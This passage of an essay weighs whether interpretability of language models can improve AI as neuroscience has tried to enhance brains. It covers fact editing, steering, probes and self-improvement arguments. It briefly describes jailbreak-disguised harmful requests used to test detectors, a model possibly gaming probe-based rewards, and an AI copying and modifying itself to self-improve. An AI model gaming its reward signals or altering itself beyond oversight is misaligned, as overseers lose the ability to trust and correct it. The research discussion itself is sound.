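Farah points out that companies have little reason to run large trials of the existing methods. Healthy people who take stimulants to study usually get them illegally from someone with a prescription, so proof that the drugs work would not create a legal market. Companies could already sell brain stimulators without such proof, because the US Food and Drug Administration had exempted these products from regulation as medical devices. By 2015 one company was selling them to video-game players and another was offering one as an alternative to coffee or meditation.

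A company with a new drug would face a different problem, because regulators have no established route for approving a drug that makes healthy people smarter. The obstacle is more practical than legal, since regulators have approved contraceptives and wrinkle treatments for people who are not ill. But the company would have to persuade them that better scores on a particular set of tests count as a benefit, without knowing in advance how large a gain they would require. Developing the drug for a disease, as Boehringer Ingelheim did with iclepertin, is less risky for the company.

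Safety standards are also stricter when a volunteer has no illness to treat, and an ethics committee is unlikely to allow brain surgery to raise a healthy person's IQ by a few points. TAK-994 caused liver damage serious enough to end its trial, even though the participants had narcolepsy and a lot to gain from treatment.

Detecting rare harms requires even larger trials than detecting small benefits. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial designed to detect an SMD of 0.2 would probably miss this harm, yet if ten million students took the drug, it would injure 10,000. People would also take an enhancer for years, and Farah notes that long-term effects are especially difficult and expensive to study. Most of the studies Husain and Mehta reviewed had not even tested repeated doses.

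### Has enhancement hardly been tried?

The obstacles to trials may help explain why some methods of cognitive enhancement have barely been tried. The poor record of those methods tells us little about whether researchers lack the knowledge or tools to make them work. Nobody has tested a memory implant in healthy volunteers. The usual smart drugs began as medical treatments, and very few companies have designed a drug for healthy people and tested it in large enough trials.

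Brain training can be tested quickly in large numbers of people. Computer exercises need no regulatory approval and carry almost no risk, and Owen's trial alone had 11,430 people. If slow trials were the main obstacle, researchers should have found a large benefit here, but they found only that people improved at the tasks they practised.

Drug companies have spent heavily on improving cognition in patients with dementia and schizophrenia, who should be easier to help because they have lost abilities that a drug might restore. Rivastigmine, which slows the breakdown of the transmitter acetylcholine, won approval for dementia. In the larger of two major trials in Parkinson's disease dementia and the related dementia with Lewy bodies, it improved scores by an average of only 2 points on a 70-point scale, according to Husain and Mehta. Damaged brains may respond less well than healthy ones,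 but the result gives little reason to think that drugs already on the market would have large effects in healthy people.

People also notice large effects without formal trials. They could tell that amphetamine kept them awake without a study of 392 volunteers per group. Millions have taken stimulants, nicotine and caffeine, and if any of these added 15 IQ points, someone would probably have noticed. Slow trials may well have hidden gains of 2 or 3 points from familiar substances, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of much larger ones. A drug that nobody has taken could still have a larger effect.

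### Comparing the explanations

| Case | What researchers knew beforehand | Did the tool suit the job? | Were the trials adequate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orexin drugs for narcolepsy | Patients lacked a specific signal | Yes, a steady level was enough | Yes | Large benefit |
| Iclepertin for schizophrenia | NMDA receptors might be underactive | Uncertain | Yes | No benefit |
| Extra NR2B in mice | NR2B affects LTP, but the theory of why was partly wrong | Yes | Small, but the effects were large | Better memory |
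| Stimulants in rested adults | Too little dopamine impairs working memory | Poorly, it acts across the brain | Mostly too small | Small benefit |
| Dual n-back | Working memory and reasoning are correlated | It improved performance at the exercise | Yes, when pooled | Little or no far transfer |

Slow trials cannot explain why the orexin drug oveporexton succeeded and iclepertin failed. Iclepertin's final trials were far larger than oveporexton's and ruled out any average benefit that was more than tiny.

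Blunt tools do not explain the difference well either, since both drugs are pills that reach the whole brain. Part of the answer is probably that wakefulness needs only a steady signal, while memory needs changes at particular synapses. But iclepertin was in one respect the more precise drug, because the brain's own activity was meant to determine where and when it worked, whereas oveporexton activates its receptor whether or not the brain is sending a signal.

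Missing knowledge explains both results more easily. By 2000, evidence from dogs, mice and patients pointed to a loss of orexin signalling as the cause of type 1 narcolepsy. Nobody had comparable evidence that underactive NMDA receptors cause the thinking problems of most people with schizophrenia. This difference in evidence existed before either drug reached its final trials, so we can say the successful drug had the better-supported theory without relying on hindsight.

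Tsien's group was partly wrong about why NR2B matters but still produced mice with much better memory. The researchers could add a gene before birth, get results from about a dozen animals, and accept side effects such as greater sensitivity to pain. A doctor with the same knowledge could not do this to a person. Blunt tools and limits on trials, as well as missing knowledge, help to explain why better memory in mice has not led to better memory in people.

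Blunt tools and slow trials are less convincing as explanations for the lack of a large gain in general intelligence. Even with a device that could safely alter any synapse in a healthy adult's brain, and as many volunteers as the trial required, a neuroscientist would not know which synapses to change.

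## What looking inside language models has and has not improved

Researchers who study artificial neural networks already have the equivalent of such a device, because they can read and change every number inside a network. They have used this access mainly on language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models are therefore another test of whether partial understanding leads to improvement.

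A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are the billions of numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, so they change with the text. Weights correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses, and activations to the firing of neurons.

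The units form a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a long list of activations, and each layer adds something to the list:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

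### Ability without understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only a language model's training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They do not fully understand the training process either. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), people found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. Theory has begun to help with decisions such as how to divide a computing budget and how to carry settings over from small models to large ones.

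Language models' abilities have still risen very quickly. The evaluation group METR measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

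The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

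So developers can greatly improve a network without knowing how it works, much as teachers raised test scores without knowing about neurons. Knowing how the network works might still help developers improve it faster.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that knowledge. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

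Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or particular patterns of increases and decreases across many units. With two units, for example, "both up" could represent one feature and "first up, second down" another, and neither unit would mean anything by itself. Features connected by weights form circuits, which carry out small computations.

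Researchers understand some small networks well. One learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, whereas a person would add and then subtract 12. For large models, Sharkey and colleagues say the field is still far from most of its goals, which include editing models and training them better.

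### Editing a fact

An early attempt to use such knowledge was to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts with a method called causal tracing. They gave the model GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and ran it three times:

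1. In the first run they recorded all the activations.
2. In the second they added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the third they kept the noise but restored the activations for one token at one layer to their recorded values.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activations must carry information about the fact.

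Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs around layer 15 had a much larger effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts like a lookup table, receiving a list of numbers that identifies the subject (the key, *k*) and returning another that describes its properties (the value, *v*).

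Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry in the table. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME finds the key for the Space Needle and searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the MLP's table of weights, *W*. If we ignore correlations between keys, which the full method allows for, the change is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new *W* by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the model now associates the Space Needle with Paris. Any key at right angles to *k* gives the same result as before, so other facts should stay intact. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. In a harder test with false statements, the edits carried over to reworded prompts and didn't affect similar subjects, while earlier methods achieved only one or the other.

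*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether editing that layer would work, which weakened what had looked like a clear case of understanding leading to control. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there.

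Part of this could be a ceiling effect, like the one in tests that healthy students find too easy. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left more than 40% for tracing to explain, on average, but tracing never added more than about 3 percentage points.

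A possible explanation is that each layer adds to a running list, so an edit at a later layer can outweigh what earlier layers added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 5 to 8 each add 2 points for "Seattle", for a total of 8. An edit at layer 15 that adds 12 points for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact, which doesn't tell an editor where a change will override it. Hase and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because rearranging a model's layers usually damages it badly, and a misplaced edit might be expected to do the same.

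Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that tracing failed to predict the effects of editing because the explanation it gave was incomplete. Tracing identified a component that mattered but did not establish, step by step, what the component did. Similarly, jamming a transistor can stop a game from running without revealing that the transistor helps to subtract. They think a full account of the steps might have correctly predicted what editing would do.

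Later work suggests that the link between locating a behaviour and editing it is even weaker. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that carefully optimised edits at random locations can change a model's behaviour about as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour was located there. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that changing one fact can also distort how a model represents related things, which harms its recall and reasoning. Newer editing methods still rely on assumptions about where models store facts.

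Tracing provided some useful rough knowledge of the mechanism, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name, the position identified by tracing. The finer detail about individual facts did not help. Replacing one fact with another can at best correct a model, and does not make it better at anything else.

### Steering a model into reasoning

Activation steering comes closer to enhancement. Researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, which changes its behaviour but not its weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to study how further training makes models better at mathematics.

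They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with "thinking" models, which are base models further trained to work through problems at length. Developers trained some of the thinking models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. They trained others with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

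The researchers first sorted the sentences in each thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Then, for each type, they found a direction that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning.

Next they built a hybrid. The base model and the thinking model both predict the next token, and if they agree, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder identifies the type of reasoning from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model, which then chooses the token. The measure of success is

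share of gap recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (thinking − base)

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each of two thinking models of the same size. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains harder competition problems.

| Training and test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
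| Distillation, GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Distillation, MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across four pairs of each kind and three problem sets, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches new kinds.

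Their argument that the hybrid could not simply be copying answers is weaker than it seems. They point out that, for the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only 5% to 12% of tokens, using a handful of directions. But in a solution of 500 tokens, steering 12% means 60 choices, and 60 choices among 15 directions could in principle convey more than 200 bits of information, far more than the 10 bits needed for a whole number below 1,000.

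Their control experiments are better evidence. In two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the type of reasoning at random recovered only 20% to 28%, and replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrid do worse than the base model. So both the directions and the choice among them matter. The low figure for distillation is harder to interpret, since those models may have learned new kinds of reasoning or the method may have failed to find the right directions.

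For reinforcement learning, then, steering seems mostly to bring out ability the model already had from earlier training. A student who knows how to check an answer but rarely does could improve in the same way. The gain is still large, since the best hybrid solved a third more of the competition problems than its base model.

But the researchers did not find a way to make a model reason better than anyone had managed before. The hybrid needs the thinking model running beside it to decide when to steer, and the thinking model nearly always scores higher on its own. Ezzyat's memory device was similarly limited, because it could steer the brain only toward states that the patient already reached at good moments. With the language models, reinforcement learning had first produced the better state by rewarding right answers, and interpretability helped explain it afterwards.

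### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Venhoff and colleagues used very small sparse autoencoders. Most researchers had used far larger ones, with thousands of features or more, hoping to list the concepts inside a model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such a list was useful for a practical task, detecting when a user is asking for help with something harmful.

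They made the task difficult by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and by making some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only for the number of words in a dangerous-sounding text. They left some of the disguises out of the training examples, so a good detector also had to work on disguises it had not been trained on.

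The rival method was a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the activations. A computer sets the weights using labelled examples, as it did for the formula that predicted when epilepsy patients would remember a word, so nobody has to know what any of the activations means.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on new disguises. A detector using one feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features handled familiar kinds of request but was clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

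Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. The features did help them find such patterns in their data, including differences in punctuation between the harmful and harmless requests. They removed these patterns before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too.

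Other groups had similar results, so the evidence does not rest on one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, had mostly been single examples with comparisons of uneven quality. Smith's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

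The result counts against one way of describing a model's internals, since translating the activations into concepts added nothing, at least for this task. But it is also a success for using those internals, because the linear probe worked from the activations and a set of labelled examples.

### Internal features as a training signal

Probes can also help to train a model. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check answers easily, as in mathematics. Checking every claim in a long answer about history or law is much harder. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's own activations to do the checking.

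Researchers at the company Goodfire wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when its text gets the claim wrong. The researchers trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights to find factual claims in its answers and estimate which were false. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning used these scores as rewards.

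A model trained in this way might learn to produce activations that score well on the probe instead of learning to tell the truth. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on the activations of the original, unchanged model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could still learn to write text that scored well without being true, but it could not raise its score just by altering its own activations.

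The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of every 100 hallucinations, training prevented 10 by making the model more accurate by default. Corrections placed in the text prevented another 35 by reducing errors later in the same answer, and removed 13 more. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to select the best.

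The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so much of the benefit comes from watching the model while it writes. Even so, this is a better result than any in fact editing, because it comes with a specific method and a measured benefit, and it improves something users care about. Scoring a correction with the probes also cost about a ninetieth as much as using the outside checker.

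That outside checker limits what the result shows about understanding. The probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, so some of the improvement came from Gemini's knowledge. The probes also needed only a reliable statistical link to those labels, not an account of how Gemma represents truth. The trained model became more reliable, but its scores on standard tests held steady, so there is no sign that it became more capable in general.

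### Building interpretability in

Studying activations has also prompted some changes in design, and Vilas and colleagues cite examples that made models more efficient or improved their architecture.

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to be interpretable from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by making interpretability one of the goals of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, can link each part of its output to words in the prompt, concepts that people understand and examples in its training data. A user can trace a bad answer to a concept and adjust that concept without retraining the model.

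Researchers often expect such constraints to make models less capable. Madsen and colleagues found that interpretability improved as their models grew, and that Steerling-8B was competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If the constraint is why Steerling-8B needed less, this would be the best evidence so far that making a model understandable can also make it more capable. But the other models probably also differed in their data and training methods, and either could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same data with the same computing power, one with the constraint and one without.

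## Whether the brain's record carries over to AI

The argument from brains to AI has four premises:

1. Neuroscientists have a real but partial understanding of the brain.
2. Their understanding has led to very little cognitive enhancement.
3. The reason is that partly understanding a complex, working system does not show how to improve it.
4. Artificial neural networks are like brains in this respect.

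If all four are true, partly understanding artificial networks will do little to improve them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out arguments about future AI in this way so that opponents can see what they must deny.

### The premises about the brain

The work on NR2B and orexin shows that neuroscientists understand some of the brain, but they know far more about synapses and wakefulness than about how anyone reasons. Vilas and colleagues use speech to illustrate the difference. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits people need to process speech, but they understood the parts of those circuits much better once they had a theory of the steps involved. They have no comparable theory of reasoning. So far people have only been able to apply knowledge of the brain's parts, so the record doesn't show what a good theory of reasoning would achieve.

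The yield is also poor, if we count only gains in healthy people. Oveporexton shows that partial understanding can be enough to repair a specific fault. The nearest equivalent in AI is Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which made a model more reliable but apparently no more capable in general. So even if all four premises are true, they only give a reason to doubt that looking inside a sound network will make it more capable, not that it can help fix particular faults.

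Of the four claims, the easiest to dispute is that neuroscience has produced little cognitive enhancement because the brain is only partly understood. Evolution, imprecise tools and slow trials may each explain some of the shortfall. The best argument for the claim is that a neuroscientist with a perfect tool would still not know which synapses to change.

But not knowing which change will work is a serious obstacle only when testing each one takes a lot of time or money. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit lock can try all 1,000 codes in under an hour, but if each attempt took a year, they would need to remember the code. Neuroscientists are in the second position, because detecting a small benefit takes hundreds of volunteers and most candidate treatments will fail. The enhancement record therefore reflects both ignorance and slow, expensive trials, and it would carry over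 to AI only if networks were like brains in both respects.

### Cheap trials

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was struck by how much easier his work is than a neuroscientist's. Researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to as many inputs as they like. A reader's notes on the essay, also called *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, add that the recordings contain no noise and that researchers know the wiring and the strength of every connection. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) contrasts this "perfect access to every computation" with neuroscientists' noisy, limited access to brains.

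Researchers can also change any weight they choose, so imprecise tools are no longer an obstacle, but they still need to know which of several billion weights to change. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor in their microprocessor, yet their methods did not reveal how it worked.

The larger difference is that a failed experiment can permanently harm a patient, for example by causing liver failure, whereas a mind running on a computer could experiment on copies of itself. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) describes two ways such a mind might improve itself. The first requires it to understand its own design well enough to know which changes are sensible. The second requires much less understanding. The mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them all, and delete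 those in which the change did harm or made no difference, all without affecting the original.

Suppose a network solves 50% of problems of some kind, and a change would raise this to 52%. Testing the old and new versions on 10,000 problems each gives about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the problems are short, computers can run this test in hours, and researchers with enough computers can test 1,000 changes at once.

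Even trials that are easy to run can mislead. If none of the 1,000 changes did anything, the luckiest version would still score about 51.6%. Researchers can deal with this by testing the best-scoring versions again on new problems. It is harder to know whether the problems measure the right thing, since a network may get better at the test and at little else, as people did with dual n-back. Sotala also acknowledges that a change could cause long-term problems that nobody sees at first. And because training a large model from scratch can take months, developers usually try a new training method on small models first and have to judge whether the benefit will carry over to large ones.

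Networks also lack the brain's evolutionary history. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on the risks of AI, explains that evolution tends to keep old parts because once other genes depend on a gene, almost any change to it breaks something else. Some of the genes that lay out the body have changed so little that humans and fruit flies still share them. A network's designers, however, can replace a component everywhere and retrain the rest to work with it.

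Chalmers thinks that a local maximum in intelligence, a point from which every small step makes things worse although much better designs exist further away, is unlikely to stop AI. One reason is that a design can vary in so many ways that some small change will probably still improve it. Unlike evolution or a doctor with a living patient, designers can also spot a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping".

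### Why networks are still hard to understand

A defender of the analogy can answer that researchers who study artificial neural networks have run into the same difficulties as neuroscientists, even with perfect access to the networks. The two groups often use the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a linear probe is essentially the same as an established technique for reading patterns in brain scans. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recommend that the two fields borrow more methods from each other.

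Brains and artificial neural networks both spread their abilities over many units. Neuroscientists have long argued about "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each represent one person or thing, and about whether to study single neurons or patterns across many. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes the same argument about artificial networks, where researchers have found that some single units respond to particular concepts but many do not.

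Showing that a part matters is also easier than finding out what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that researchers have used interventions to show that a component affects behaviour without identifying its role in the computation, and that neuroscientists have repeatedly faced this problem. Mapping every part does not solve this problem. Vilas and colleagues cite a verdict that projects to map the brain's wiring "overpromised and underdelivered", and say one reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds to a single step in a mental process. Most explanations of language models still cover only a few abilities, prompts or units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in 2025 that people had made little use of mechanistic interpretability outside research.

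The effect of changing a brain or a model depends on the context. A dopamine drug can help one person and harm another, and the directions that Venhoff and colleagues used to steer base models were useful mainly when applied at the right moments.

The most interesting likeness is that training, like natural selection, has already taken many of the easy gains. Suppose a network's error depends on one weight, *w*, like this:

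error = 2 + (w − 5)²

Training moves *w* towards 5, where the error is 2. Moving *w* away from 5 in either direction increases the error, much as any change in dopamine harms a person already at the top of the inverted U. Small changes to any of the weights in a fully trained network also increase its error. An interpretability researcher who edits a few weights is trying to improve a network that training has already adjusted billions of times.

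This is a good argument against expecting much from small edits, but it has limits. Developers often stop training a large model while it is still improving. Training also reduces only the error it measures, which for a base model is error in predicting text. The weights were never tuned to solve problems, which may be why steering could help so much with mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues' second answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge relies on the same kind of mismatch. Finally, training adjusts only the weights. People choose the network's design, its data and the training procedure, and they have had only a few years to improve those choices.

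Networks are therefore hard to understand, as brains are, but it is easier to test a change to a network and keep it if it works. The argument needs networks to resemble brains in both respects, so it fails at the fourth premise when applied to improving AI in general.

### Will interpretability speed up AI improvement?

The brain's record might still support the narrower conclusion that interpretability will not make AI improve faster. The results so far fit this conclusion. Tracing where a model stores facts barely helped researchers choose where to edit them, and steering mostly brought out abilities that models already had. These researchers had excellent tools, so missing knowledge is a better explanation for their modest results than for neuroscience's, where poor tools may also be a cause.

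But cheap trials also weaken this conclusion, because they make partial understanding more useful. Suppose one in 100 randomly chosen changes would improve a system, and partial understanding raises that to three in 100. Researchers would then need to try about 33 changes, on average, to find a good one, instead of 100. For a network, this could cut the cost of progress by two-thirds. For the brain, the same understanding would be nearly useless, because each trial needs 784 people to detect an SMD of 0.2, so 33 trials would still take about 26,000 volunteers for each success.

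Fully understanding an AI system could lead to much larger gains. Sotala cites a production-planning test problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. People wrote those algorithms and knew how they worked. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so the example does not show what interpretability will achieve, but it is a reason to keep trying to understand these models.

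Interpretability is also a younger field than neuroscience. Its small effect on AI's abilities so far is moderate evidence that the effect will stay small while understanding remains this patchy, but weak evidence about what would happen if understanding improved a lot.

### Can an AI improve itself without understanding itself?

The human record suggests that an AI could improve itself without first understanding itself, even if doubts about interpretability are justified. Iodine and schooling raised scores on intelligence tests, and embryo selection probably would too, although none of the people who developed these methods could have explained how a brain reasons.

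Schooling is a slow kind of self-improvement, because people who went to school teach the next generation, and some of their pupils become better teachers. Selection could work the same way in AI, but much faster. Parents can choose the best of ten embryos once, but the next round of selection has to wait a generation. A developer, or an AI doing a developer's job, can pick the best of ten small networks, make ten variations on it and choose again the next day.

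Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change that. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer without needing to know what the finished network has learned.

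Chalmers expects enhanced brains to play a smaller part. An enhanced person might find further enhancements, but biological tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

An AI that tried to understand itself would have some advantages. Sotala suggests that designers could build one to be easy to understand, and that it might read its own design documents. Today's language models have no such documents for what they learned in training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests a language model on a related task, which is closer to reading a program than to recording from a brain. The model is given another network's weights as text and cannot run the network.

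None of this shows that self-improvement would be fast or continue for long. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. If the first improvement adds 10% to a system's intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosive rise requires each gain in intelligence to produce at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers finds this plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

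Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the possibilities to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each reaction sets off fewer than one more on average. In the scenario Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", the return on work grows only as its logarithm. A thousand units of work produce a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises it to just 6.915. Attempts to enhance people with drugs, genes and implants also fail in this scenario, because most intelligence turns out to be impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost.

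The poor record of cognitive enhancement is weak evidence that AI progress will fizzle. Enhancement would also have gone badly if intelligence were easy to increase in principle but neuroscientists lacked the knowledge, tools and volunteers to do it. Some people are also naturally far more intelligent than average, so ordinary biology can produce high intelligence without needing far more resources.

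Yudkowsky argues that human history may be a poor guide to how fast AI could improve. People have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further gains, but they could never use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic procedures. An AI could do the equivalent, so its abilities should grow faster than ours did. This is a good reason not to treat human history as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be.

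Improving a system by trial and error, without understanding it, may also damage something the tests don't measure. Tsien's mice became better at remembering but also more sensitive to pain. Yudkowsky warned in the 2006 draft that people might build a powerful AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how they work together, and wrongly believe that it would be friendly. Understanding may be more necessary for checking what a more capable AI will do than for making it more capable.

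### What is left of the complexity brake

In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves wrote that a singularity on anything like Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in understanding every facet of the human brain. Cannon (2011) replied within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that this was unnecessary because people could scan a brain in enough detail and run the result on a computer without knowing how the brain worked.

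However, the complexity brake argument did not assume that understanding was the only route to AI. According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves also considered duplicating a brain and building a mind from scratch, and they thought the brake would slow AI research too. Refuting them therefore requires showing that at least one of these other routes was fast, not just that developers do not understand their own models.

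Cannon chose the wrong route, since the worm's wiring map has shown how little we can predict from a scan without knowing how the parts behave. Building AI from scratch has gone much better. The time horizons METR measures have grown very quickly, with little help from any theory of how the models work. If something has been slowing AI research, more money, computing power and talent have so far more than made up for it.

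AI progress could still slow later for a reason unrelated to understanding. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that together they would only double the first AI's intelligence. Naam calls this assumption optimistic. The history of cognitive enhancement cannot test it, because no treatment has yet made a healthy person so much smarter that they could design a better treatment.
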